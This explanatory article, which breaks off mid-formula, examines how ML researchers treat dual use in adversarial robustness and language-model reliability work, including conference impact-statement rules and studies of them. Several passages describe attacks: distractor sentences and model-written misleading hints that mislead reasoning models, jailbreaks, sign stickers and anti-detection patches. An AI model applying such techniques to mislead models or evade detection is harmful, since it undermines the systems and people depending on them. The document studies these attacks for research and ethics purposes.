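# How machine learning researchers weigh misuse against social benefit in work on adversarial robustness and language model reliability

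## What robustness, reliability and dual use mean

Machine learning models learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They now read road signs, match faces, filter malware and answer questions in chat, and they sometimes fail in ways that no person would. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working when someone alters its inputs or its training data to make it fail. Reliability is how consistently a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gives correct answers, follows instructions and completes tasks. Researchers who improve either one usually present the work as protective. But the improvements help anyone who runs the model, including censors, surveillance agencies and criminals as well as carmakers and hospitals.

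### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known image case comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to fool a classifier, a model that gives an image a single label. A person would still have seen a stop sign with stickers on it, but the classifier labeled it a speed limit sign, as the researchers intended, in every image taken in the lab and in 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving vehicle. However, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a paper on a related attack, another group found that the same stickers did not fool the best object detectors of the time. A detector has to find objects in a whole scene before it labels them, which is closer to what a car needs.

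Added words can cause a model to make errors, just as stickers can. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the probability of getting at least 10 heads in 12 flips of a fair coin, given that the first two flips are heads. The correct answer is 7/128. When they added a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, the model's answer changed to 7/32, four times the correct value.

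The researchers found such sentences by automated search. One language model rewrote maths problems, up to 20 times each, until a second, fairly cheap model, DeepSeek V3, got them wrong. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step, also got about 114 of the rewritten problems wrong. From these the researchers picked three sentences that can be added to the end of any problem. On 225 test problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences caused an error, so the attacker gets three tries. The remark about cats may also get too much credit. If the paper's breakdown lists the sentences in the order in which it introduces them, that remark alone left R1's error rate unchanged, while a misleading question ("Could the answer possibly be around 175?") doubled it.

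R1 is an old model now, but later models have shown the same weakness. In *Seirênes* (2026), researchers trained a small model to write misleading hints, which also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two far stronger commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. A typical hint starts with a correct step and then introduces a false one.

### Training against the worst case

A change too small to see can alter a model's answer, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to many tiny changes adding up. If a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, an attacker can shift every pixel by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, the sum moves by ε*mn*. No single pixel changes visibly, but the total change grows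 with the number of pixels, and even a modest colour photograph has more than 100,000 values to shift. Digital images often store only 256 levels per pixel, so a model should ignore changes smaller than one level.

Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same size, because its effects on the network's output mostly cancel out. Training on noise also protects a network far less than training on adversarial examples. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training it on such examples cut that to 17.9%, while training it on random noise left it at 86% to 90%.

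Adversarial training is this remedy: training a model on altered inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

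Here *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is its correct label. These pairs come from 𝒟, the distribution of data on which the model has to work. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are θ (theta). The alteration is δ (delta), and 𝒮 is the set of alterations the attacker can make, in this case all those that shift no pixel by more than ε. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer for the altered input *x* + δ gets worse. The inner "max" selects the alteration that gives the largest loss, 𝔼 averages that loss over the data, and the outer "min" selects the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

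Training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. The attack starts from a random point within the limit, shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past ε, and repeats. The model then takes an ordinary training step on the result. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly against the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% of small colour photographs. This training usually lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent.

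The objective does not guarantee anything about alterations outside 𝒮. Security engineers start with a threat model, a broader description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The set 𝒮 covers only what the attacker can do, and often unrealistically. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny pixel changes and would not confine themselves to them if they could. The stickers on the stop sign, for example, were in plain view. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else.

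### Three properties under two names

Papers use "robustness" and "reliability" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

The objective above measures resistance to deliberate attack. Researchers usually report it as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after an attacker has made the most damaging change to each one that the limit allows.

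Robustness can also mean stability under natural changes, such as rain on a camera or a customer's odd wording, where nobody is searching for the most harmful input. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and do not study attacks. They tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and divided each agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy. Most of the 15 models coped well when tools failed or data formats changed, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced accuracy much more for some models than for others.

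Chatbot users probably care most about consistent correctness. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and three out of five score only 0.04. Zero successes also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. They separated consistency from accuracy to see whether the two improve together, and found that 24 months of more capable models had brought only small gains in reliability. A claim that a method makes a model "more reliable" in the everyday sense needs evidence of both consistency and accuracy.

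The same sentence can be an accident or an attack, depending on why the user wrote it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another test of agents, lists irrelevant context among the things ordinary users put in their instructions. A remark about cats is natural variation when a chatty user adds it, but an attack when someone searched for it to make the agent fail.

For chatbots, resistance to attack also means resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Developers use alignment training to make a model follow chosen preferences or written rules, including rules about what to refuse. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get around rules the developer chose.

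### Dual use and the two kinds of misuse

Research is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous drone that delivers packages, which need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. The term has a narrower meaning in export law, where the European Union applies it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

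In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) conducted a survey with 48 complete responses, then defined dual use in language research as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. The definition emphasizes intent and excludes tools whose main use is already harmful; their example is software that predicts which offenders will reoffend. It also excludes what they call sanction, roughly violence that those in power regard as justified. Read strictly, that could exempt a government's surveillance whenever the government approves of it, although surveillance by states and companies was among the harms respondents named most often. The broader definition does not make this exception.

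Most disagreements about robustness research depend on who is misusing the system. An outsider does not control the system and has to trick or break it, for example with stickers or a jailbreak. An owner decides what the system is for. A ministry that uses face recognition to follow dissidents is an owner in this sense, and so is a gang that runs its own copy of a published model to write scam messages. Brundage and colleagues consider both people who deploy AI to harm others and people who compromise someone else's system. The NIST terminology covers only outsiders, because Vassilev and colleagues define "misuse enablement" as getting round the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Under that definition, owners cannot misuse their own systems. This boundary is sensible for a security manual but poor for judging effects on society, because a defence that makes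 a system harder for outsiders to subvert also makes it a more dependable tool for whatever the owner intends, including harm.

### One detector in a car and in a police camera

For *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), researchers printed a patterned patch, about 40 centimetres square, that hides the person holding it from software that detects people in video. They presented it as a security risk, since an intruder could use it to get past a camera guarding a building. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) describes a defence for YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. Its developers added "patch" as a category of object and trained the detector on 200 different patches. The detector then drew one box around the person and another around the patch.

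If a carmaker installs the defended detector, the car now detects a pedestrian whose clothing carries such a pattern, whether by chance or as a prank, and the defence may save a life. If a police force installs the same detector in a camera above a demonstration, it also detects a protester who wears the patch to avoid being followed by the police. The second box marks that protester as someone who tried to hide.

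In the training objective, *x* is the video frame, *y* is where the people are, δ is the patch and 𝒮 is the set of patches that a person could carry. All four can be identical for a detector in a car and a detector above a demonstration. The "adversary" is whoever chooses δ. No symbol represents that person's reasons, or what the operator does once the detector has given the right answer. Mądry and colleagues cite both self-driving cars and face recognition as reasons to want robust models, and they are right to group them mathematically, since the same objective applies to both.

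Researchers cannot easily build a defence that works only for good causes. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) quotes Yang and colleagues, who wrote that no machine learning technique for improving robustness "can be applied only to positive-impact applications". A defence protects a system, and whether that is good depends on what the system does. An "attack" can also protect people. For example, a protective perturbation is a small change people make to their own photos or art so that models cannot learn from them or recognise them.

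How much a paper matters also depends on its marginal contribution, which is what it adds to what people could already do. If the police in the example already had a detector that worked despite the patches, another published defence would change little for the protester.

Researchers discuss such considerations in an impact statement, the part of a paper about its effects on society. The machine learning conference NeurIPS required one with every submission in 2020. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, warn in theirs that developers may game reliability scores, that a reliable agent may still pursue the wrong goals, and that people may use good scores to justify premature deployment. They do not mention an owner who uses a reliable agent to cause harm. A reviewer who thinks a paper has ethical problems can raise an ethics flag, a formal request that someone examine them.

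## What conferences ask for and what authors write

NeurIPS replaced its compulsory impact statement with a checklist in 2021, after one year. Depending on the conference, an author with a new defence against adversarial examples may have to write a page about the people it affects, or may need only two sentences that the organisers have already drafted. Several groups of researchers have read what authors write under such rules. In the one sample limited to attacks and defences, most authors treated robustness as good without asking what the system was for.

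### NeurIPS from 2020 to 2026

The 2020 call for papers told authors to discuss the ethical aspects of their work and its future consequences for society, good and bad, in a statement that did not count toward the page limit. The organisers gave little further guidance, and some of it was confusing (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*). Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that it had no foreseeable consequence for society, and some copied the organisers' sentence saying so.

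About 9% of submissions had no statement, although every accepted paper had to include one in its final version. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. Most respondents had spent less than two hours on the statement, and many saw it as a burden.

The 2021 programme chairs dropped the separate statement. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors now answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to a list of questions about reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and societal impact, and could discuss harms wherever they fitted best in the paper. This discussion counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues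 (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, point out that authors could fill the extra page with something else, so a paragraph about harms had to compete for space with, say, another experiment. The checklist's question about societal impact covered only negative impacts.

NeurIPS has restored positive impacts to its 2026 checklist, and in item 10 it asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society. Authors justify their answer in one or two sentences. They may answer "no" if they explain why, and a "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS does reject papers without review if they lack the checklist.

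NeurIPS asks authors to consider the harm that could result when people use a technology as intended and it works, when they use it as intended but it gives wrong results, and when they misuse it. Robustness research aims to reduce wrong results, but its own risks often come from technology that works correctly, such as a face recognition system that accurately identifies a dissident for the ministry that runs it. An author who thinks only about misuse could easily miss this case, because the ministry is using the system as intended.

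NeurIPS expects much of the research to be foundational and asks authors to point out a negative application only if there is a direct path to it. It gives the example of a better image generator, which people could use to make deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. A paper about a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks is exempt, according to NeurIPS, even though the algorithm would let people train deepfake generators faster.

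Some robustness research is more generic than the rest. Mądry and colleagues' formulation of adversarial training is close to a generic algorithm, because the same objective works for road signs, faces and handwritten digits. The person detector that resists printed patches has a much more direct use in police cameras. NeurIPS gives no example from robustness research, so authors have to decide for themselves whether the exemption for generic algorithms applies. A sensible reading is that it ends once authors test their method on faces or pedestrians, because they have then shown that it works for a use they would otherwise call remote.

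The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook gives reviewers rather different guidance. It lists two examples of a clear ethics concern that a reviewer can raise without consulting an ethics expert. One is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and the other is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The reviewer may then recommend revision or rejection. An author could therefore rely on the exemption for generic algorithms and still have a reviewer who considers the paper deficient. The Code of Ethics in the same handbook goes further and strongly discourages any work that "could be used to deny people rights to privacy, speech, health, liberty", which, taken literally, would include most research on computer vision.

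If authors find a negative impact, NeurIPS suggests optional measures to reduce it, such as restricting access to a model, monitoring misuse and "providing defenses in addition to attacks". ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for conferences on language processing, lists nearly the same measures and advises authors to cite earlier work on them.

The advice to publish a defence with an attack assumes that the attack is the dangerous part. This is true of an attack that could make a hospital's model misread a scan, but not of one that protects people, such as a protective perturbation, because the defence would show the model's owner how to remove the protection. Researchers who publish only a defence have no matching advice, and could reasonably answer item 10 by listing the benefits and adding that attackers might adapt.

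### ICML and USENIX Security

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its ethics rules from those of NeurIPS. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data. They must discuss those risks and give reasons for their decisions, and ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce the risks. They need not fully discuss risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways".

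This exemption resembles the one at NeurIPS but is narrower if taken literally. Police use of a training method for image models may be several steps removed from the paper, so a NeurIPS author could say that the path is not direct. An ICML author could hardly call that use unforeseeable, because ICML itself reminds authors that the European Union's AI Act bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions. Reviewers can also flag a paper for inappropriate applications, including those that raise human rights concerns, and ICML gives research on weapons as an example.

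ICML also has a policy on impact statements for 2026 and has made the statement easy to write. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, a blog post by Jessica from early 2024, quotes a ready-made text that ICML offered to authors with little to say. The text states that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warned authors to consider first whether something did need discussion, since the statement would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper.

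Jessica, who had worked on the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, found the text slightly amusing because readers learn only that the work matters to society. She proposed that authors discuss impacts alongside related research and cite published criticism of similar technology. She reasoned that machine learning researchers already know how to review a literature, while few have training in predicting social harm. One commenter objected that authors would copy the same few critical references into every paper, whatever their quality, and that empty statements at least do no damage beyond wasting time. The proposal has some merit for robustness papers. An author who had to cite the published literature on surveillance and on tools that help people avoid it would at least come across the protester's point of view.

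The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference on computer security, asks for much more. Under USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), every submission needs an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". The chairs can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate. Authors may justify another approach, but by default they carry out a stakeholder analysis:

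1. They identify everyone the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself.
2. They describe how the research affected each of these groups, and how publication may affect them now and in future.
3. They state the ethical principles they used. USENIX suggests starting with the Menlo Report, a set of US guidelines for research on computers and networks, whose principles are beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm), respect for persons, justice, and respect for law and public interest.
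4. They describe possible harms, including violations of rights that cause no tangible loss, and explain which harms they have reduced and which remain.
5. They explain why they decided to do the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

Authors can reach these decisions by weighing harms against benefits, by asking whether the work violates anyone's rights, or by doing both. If the two approaches lead to different decisions, authors must explain how they chose. USENIX adds that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it. It also tells authors not to pick the decision they want and then look for an ethical argument to support it, and not to assume that the analysis in a similar earlier paper applies to theirs.

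USENIX also requires papers on the security of machine learning to include a threat model, which describes the attacker, the parts of the system under attack, and how general and practical the attack is. The threat model complements the stakeholder analysis. For the patch-resistant detector, the protester would appear in the threat model as an attacker and in the appendix as a person whom the research may harm. An author who has to write both descriptions has a fair chance of noticing that they are about the same person. Nothing in the NeurIPS checklist requires that comparison. However, USENIX accepts robustness papers only if they involve a deliberate adversary, so a paper on coping with noisy data would need another venue.

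### What authors wrote about attacks and defences

The 2020 NeurIPS statements are the best evidence of how robustness researchers describe their own work, because everyone had to write one in a separate section. Albert and colleagues used them to study research on attacks and defences. They searched the titles of accepted papers for fragments such as "adversar", "robust", "poison" and "attack", read the 154 papers they found, and kept the 91 that dealt with someone deliberately interfering with a model. This excluded, for example, papers on natural shifts in data that did not discuss attacks, and papers on extracting private training data.

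Four study authors labelled each statement. They first read most of the 16 papers the conference had chosen as spotlights, noted common assumptions and turned these into questions. All four labelled each spotlight paper, and two of them, picked at random, labelled each of the other 75. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They had also planned to record whether the papers' authors assumed that technology is neutral, but dropped the question because they could not judge it reliably.

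In three of the 91 papers, the only statement was that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences. The table gives the results for the other 88.

| What the coders looked for | Statements out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Mainly restates conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Names a possible application | 36 |
| Cites other work | 28 |
| Discusses limitations of the paper | 22 |
| Names at least one negative impact | 45 |
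| Negative impact: security | 23 |
| Negative impact: other harm to society | 13 |
| Negative impact: harms of the wider field | 13 |
| Negative impact: the environment | 5 |
| Considers the ethics of doing the research itself | 5 |
| Treats robustness as good in itself | 62 yes, 11 no, 15 unclear |
| Treats attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 yes, 8 no, 42 unclear |

About half the statements named a negative impact. The most common was security, where authors mostly worried that adversaries would use a published attack, which is misuse by outsiders. Only 13 statements, about one in seven, named some other specific harm to society. According to Albert and colleagues, most authors did not mention that robustness may be undesirable if the owner uses the system for unethical or anti-democratic purposes.

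The coders classed 62 statements as assuming "robustness as a final value", and in philosophy a final value is something worth having for its own sake. But they note that statements of this type often described robustness as a prerequisite for using AI where safety is critical. An author who wants robust models to make cars safe values robustness as a means. The 62 statements seem to share a presentation of robustness as desirable, without adding that whether it is desirable depends on the system. They still make up a striking 85% of the statements, leaving out the 15 unclear cases.

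The coders were also critics of the field. They began their paper by arguing that attacks can help people resist surveillance and control, and two of them had already co-written a paper on the politics of adversarial machine learning. They chose their questions after reading the spotlight papers, then applied them to those same papers. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and whether a statement cites other work leaves little room for opinion. But deciding whether it treats robustness as good in itself takes judgment, and a coder who liked the field better might have marked more statements "unclear". People with other views could check the results by coding the same 88 statements.

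A statement also doesn't necessarily show what its authors believe. Many authors wrote theirs quickly, for a new requirement, with no reward for doing it well. An author may know that police forces buy person detectors but leave it out to avoid trouble with a reviewer, an employer or a funder, or may mention self-driving cars because everybody does. Albert and colleagues allow for this by drawing their conclusion about researchers' values only if the statements reflect those values accurately.

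They also recorded who paid for the research. Of the 91 papers, 32 had funding from the military, 60 from other parts of government and 28 from industry, with many papers in more than one group. Military funding is relevant because armed forces might use the results, but authors generally did not discuss how their funding might affect the work's impact. Albert and colleagues say it would be too simple to conclude that military money leads directly to offensive technology. The figures also don't show whether researchers with military funding wrote different statements from the rest.

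### Larger samples

Nanayakkara and colleagues studied statements from all areas of machine learning. They put 1,899 NeurIPS 2020 papers in random order and read statements until new ones added few new themes, stopping after 300. The first author coded the statements, and all three authors met periodically to check how the themes fitted together. Robustness or reliability came up in 64 of the 300 statements (21%). Because the order was random, the share among all the papers is probably between about 17% and 26%. Efficiency came up in 90 statements, bias in 72 and privacy in 58.

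The 64 statements are those that discuss the theme at all, so the number does not show how many authors saw a risk in robustness. The description of the theme suggests that few did. Authors cited robustness as a merit of their work, or a lack of it as a limitation. They often treated it as a technical result without explaining how it would affect anyone outside the field, although some mentioned safety. Some authors who wrote about other technical merits did see the connection with surveillance. One group warned that making neural network hardware cheaper could worsen "heavy surveillance", and another that a method which generalises to more applications raises serious privacy concerns. Nanayakkara and colleagues' examples for robustness contain no such warning, although the same reasoning would apply.

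Ashurst and colleagues covered all 1,898 papers in their version of the proceedings, mostly by automatic counting. The average statement had 169 words, and half had 138 or fewer. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers read every statement of 60 words or fewer and classed 185 of them, 10% of the total, as opting out. The share was 25% in theory papers and 2% in applications papers. Robustness research includes both proofs about abstract classifiers and tests on real cameras, so researchers working on similar defences may see their duties quite differently.

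Their word counts give a rough idea of what authors had in mind. "Robust" appeared 309 times and "robustness" 260 times, while "surveillance" appeared 79 times. At most 79 statements, about 4%, therefore used the word "surveillance", though others may have described it in different words. The count for "adversarial", 296, is harder to interpret because the word is also part of the name of generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator unrelated to attacks.

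Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement, respectively. They call this a crude measure. An author who writes that a method could help hospitals names a benefit without using a synonym of "positive", so the real tilt toward benefits may be larger. About 80% of statements contained a synonym of "negative", but they did not necessarily name a harm. Albert and colleagues read the statements in their own, narrower sample and found a negative impact in only about half.

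Part of the reason, Ashurst and colleagues suggest, may be that some authors confused the task with that set by funding agencies, which also ask for "broader impacts" but expect applicants to advertise the benefits. They add that researchers have an incentive to focus on minor risks, or on risks that do not threaten their own interests or their employer's. Their dataset cannot separate these explanations, because an author who was confused, busy or cautious could have written the same short, positive statement.

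Computer security has a longer tradition of discussing research ethics, but most of its papers don't discuss ethics either. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* examined all 1,154 papers that four leading security conferences published in 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them, or 73%. Most of those 839 papers presented theory, proofs, better system designs or ways to detect vulnerabilities. A typical defence for a machine learning model would fit among them. By contrast, 102 of the 116 papers that reported studies with human subjects discussed ethics.

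Only 159 papers, 14% of the total, discussed balancing or reducing risks. Even that count is generous, because the researchers' examples include papers that reported doing no harm and so had nothing to balance. More papers, 257, discussed telling the affected company about a vulnerability. This is good practice for someone who has found an attack, but it offers no guidance to someone who has found a defence, because the company will welcome the defence and the people it watches won't hear about it.

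The study has limits. Three researchers shared the coding, and after the first 460 papers only one person coded each paper, although the lead author checked a random 10% of all papers. The coders may have missed ethical discussions that used unusual language. The sample covers all of computer security, not just machine learning. None of the four conferences required a discussion of ethics in 2024, so the 73% is best read as what authors did when they had a choice. USENIX began to require one the following year.

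### Four recurring arguments

Authors who do discuss the effects of their work tend to use the same few arguments. The examples here come from papers from 2020 and 2025, and some are about other kinds of research. They illustrate how each argument works but don't show how often authors use it.

**Safety-critical uses.** Authors say that robustness matters because people's lives will depend on the model. Albert and colleagues found a possible application in 36 statements, and most of the examples were self-driving cars or healthcare. In the larger sample, Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one paper that mentions self-driving cars and another that mentions diagnosis, where a doctor needs to know how confident the model is. Authors also make this argument in introductions, where no conference asks for it. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) write in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*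 that unreliable predictions under attack call into question the use of deep learning in "critical domains". They studied graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them, and found that the numbers a network starts with affect how well it resists attack after training. Different ways of choosing those numbers produced gaps of up to 50%.

To claim that a particular method makes cars safer, a paper needs evidence that the method works on a car's data, against failures that cars actually meet. It isn't enough that a car must not fail and that a robust model fails less often. The argument also leaves out other people who want reliable models. Making graph networks robust is useful for analysing molecules, but the links in a graph can also be phone calls. A robust model could help an agency map a protest movement even when members add false contacts.

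Some authors argue that their method is general-purpose, with so many uses that they cannot be responsible for any one of them, or cannot usefully discuss them. Yang and colleagues offered a thoughtful version in 2020 when they remarked that no robustness technique serves only good causes, which at least accepts that bad uses exist. Hoang and colleagues wrote the same year that applying their work to real data could raise ethical questions, but called this an "indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect". Both NeurIPS and ICML now accept some form of the argument in their exemptions.

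There is a decent case for it, since the inventor of a training algorithm may know no more than any reader about who will use it, and forcing inventors to speculate produces the filler that Jessica complained about. Albert and colleagues reply that a general method is not neutral. A faster way to process large datasets is open to everyone, but it mainly helps those who have large datasets. Robustness is similarly worth most to people who already run a system that others want to fool. An author can therefore predict that a general method will favor people who already have such data or systems, even without knowing which of them will benefit.

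The argument that a method is too general for its authors to foresee its uses applies to benefits as well as harms. Authors who mention safer cars in the introduction, but say in the impact statement that their method is too general for them to foresee surveillance, are using two different standards. They should discuss both uses or neither.

Authors may accept that people could misuse their work but argue that those people already have what they need. Biggs and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their method improved existing capabilities and "does not introduce a radical new capability in machine learning". They concluded that it was unlikely to help people misuse technology that was already available to anyone.

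The claim that a paper adds nothing new for misuse can be a very good argument. A tenth defence that performs like the other nine gives a surveillance agency almost nothing. But conferences publish papers because they are new, so the same authors have usually spent eight pages explaining that their method beats the others. If it raises accuracy under attack from 50% to 70%, it does so for everyone who uses it. Readers can check the claim against the comparison with earlier methods that most papers already contain. For the argument to hold, authors would also have to show that the earlier methods are available, with working code and at a cost that users who might misuse them can afford.

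In 2025, Sri Ramulu and colleagues wrote that they hoped their own study would help the field think about ethics, and that this would outweigh the risks. The study collected data about other researchers' papers and included interviews with 24 security researchers, so one risk was a small chance that someone could identify an interviewee. Their argument is fairly good because they said who was at risk, removed identifying details, withheld full transcripts and decided not to publish all their data about the papers. The interviewees had also agreed to take part and could withdraw.

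Robustness researchers have a harder case to make because the people whom a better surveillance system would harm are not participants in the study, have not consented, and will probably never hear of the paper. The benefits may also go to other people, such as car passengers, so a net benefit would do little for a protester harmed by surveillance. USENIX tells authors to list the advantages and disadvantages and explain why each one matters. An author who writes only that the benefits outweigh the risks leaves out this explanation.

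## Stating and testing the benefit for self-driving cars

Authors who say that a robust model will make self-driving cars safer often do so in a single sentence. Spelled out, the claim has four parts:

1. Someone alters what a car's cameras see in order to cause an error.
2. The alteration works on a car that people actually drive.
3. The proposed defence stops it.
4. A carmaker installs the defence.

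The benefit is zero if any part is false, and it shrinks quickly if each part is only sometimes true. Suppose that cars meet altered road signs 1,000 times a year, 7% of the alterations work, the defence stops half of those, and one car in ten has the defence. The defence would then prevent three or four misread signs a year (1,000 × 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.5). These numbers are invented, apart from the 7%, which is close to what researchers measured on commercial cars.

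### Who would alter a road sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed well over 50 papers on defences. Nearly all the papers assumed the same attacker, one who is given an ordinary input at random and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work this way, and found no convincing example. They thought the stop sign, perhaps the most common motivation in these papers, was a poor one.

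Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against every model. Designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for signs blown over by the wind and junctions where the sign is missing. A car that copes safely with a missing sign will probably also cope with one that stickers have hidden from its camera, even if its classifier is not robust.

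Stickers do have some advantages. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attack people are less likely to notice is easier to deny and may last longer. A road crew will replace a fallen sign, but may leave one with odd stickers on it for months. They also counted the effort and expertise that stickers require as a drawback, but these matter less now that AI systems can write the code. Their argument applies less well when the attacker wants a car to see a sign that isn't there, although the attacker could also do that by putting a stolen stop sign on a pole.

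These arguments rest on what attackers would find easiest, not on a count of incidents. An author who claims to protect cars from attackers should cite incidents, or at least explain who would gain from causing the error. Gilmer and colleagues recommend the example of the spam researchers Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who saw that spammers were misspelling words to get past filters and built a filter that resisted the trick.

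The size of the literature on attacks reflects how much researchers study them and doesn't show that attackers are common. A list at Waseda University contains 2,806 papers on adversarial examples and related attacks from the year to 1 September 2026, including 226 from August. Software selects the papers by their resemblance to an older, larger list, so the count is approximate. The August papers include AdROD, a robust object detector for self-driving cars, and a method for reading traffic signs more robustly.

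### Trying the attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Two later demonstrations used one car model each, and one didn't name the model. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four recent cars from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States and tried three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector.

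None of the attacks' inventors had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. The rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better. The team assumed that an attacker cannot inspect a car's software, so they designed each pattern to fool a detector that anyone can download, printed it, and checked whether it also fooled the cars. They used two such detectors for each attack.

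Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, including one car that could read both. The researchers tested each of these five pairs of car and sign with three attacks and two detectors, for a total of 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

The cars read the unaltered signs every time, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked on all three drives. Overall, the attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models. The original results also poorly predicted which attacks would work. One of the two successes came from an attack that had fooled unfamiliar models only 18.9% of the time, and the attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

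The 6.67% average is reassuring for most drivers, but not for the owner of the car on which both attacks succeeded. Both were on stop signs, and an attacker who printed all six stop sign patterns would have found two that worked against that car on every drive.

Three drives are also too few for any single zero to mean much, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. The total of 84 failures in 90 drives is much stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure looks too high, because they added up all the sales of five brands after testing one model from each of four.

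### Why a car can be harder to fool than its detector

Part of the explanation may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a phantom sign has to work only once.

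Suppose that the car has *m* chances to detect and memorise a sign on its way there, and that the attack fools the detector on chance *j* with probability *f<sub>j</sub>*. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of hiding a sign and of creating a phantom one are

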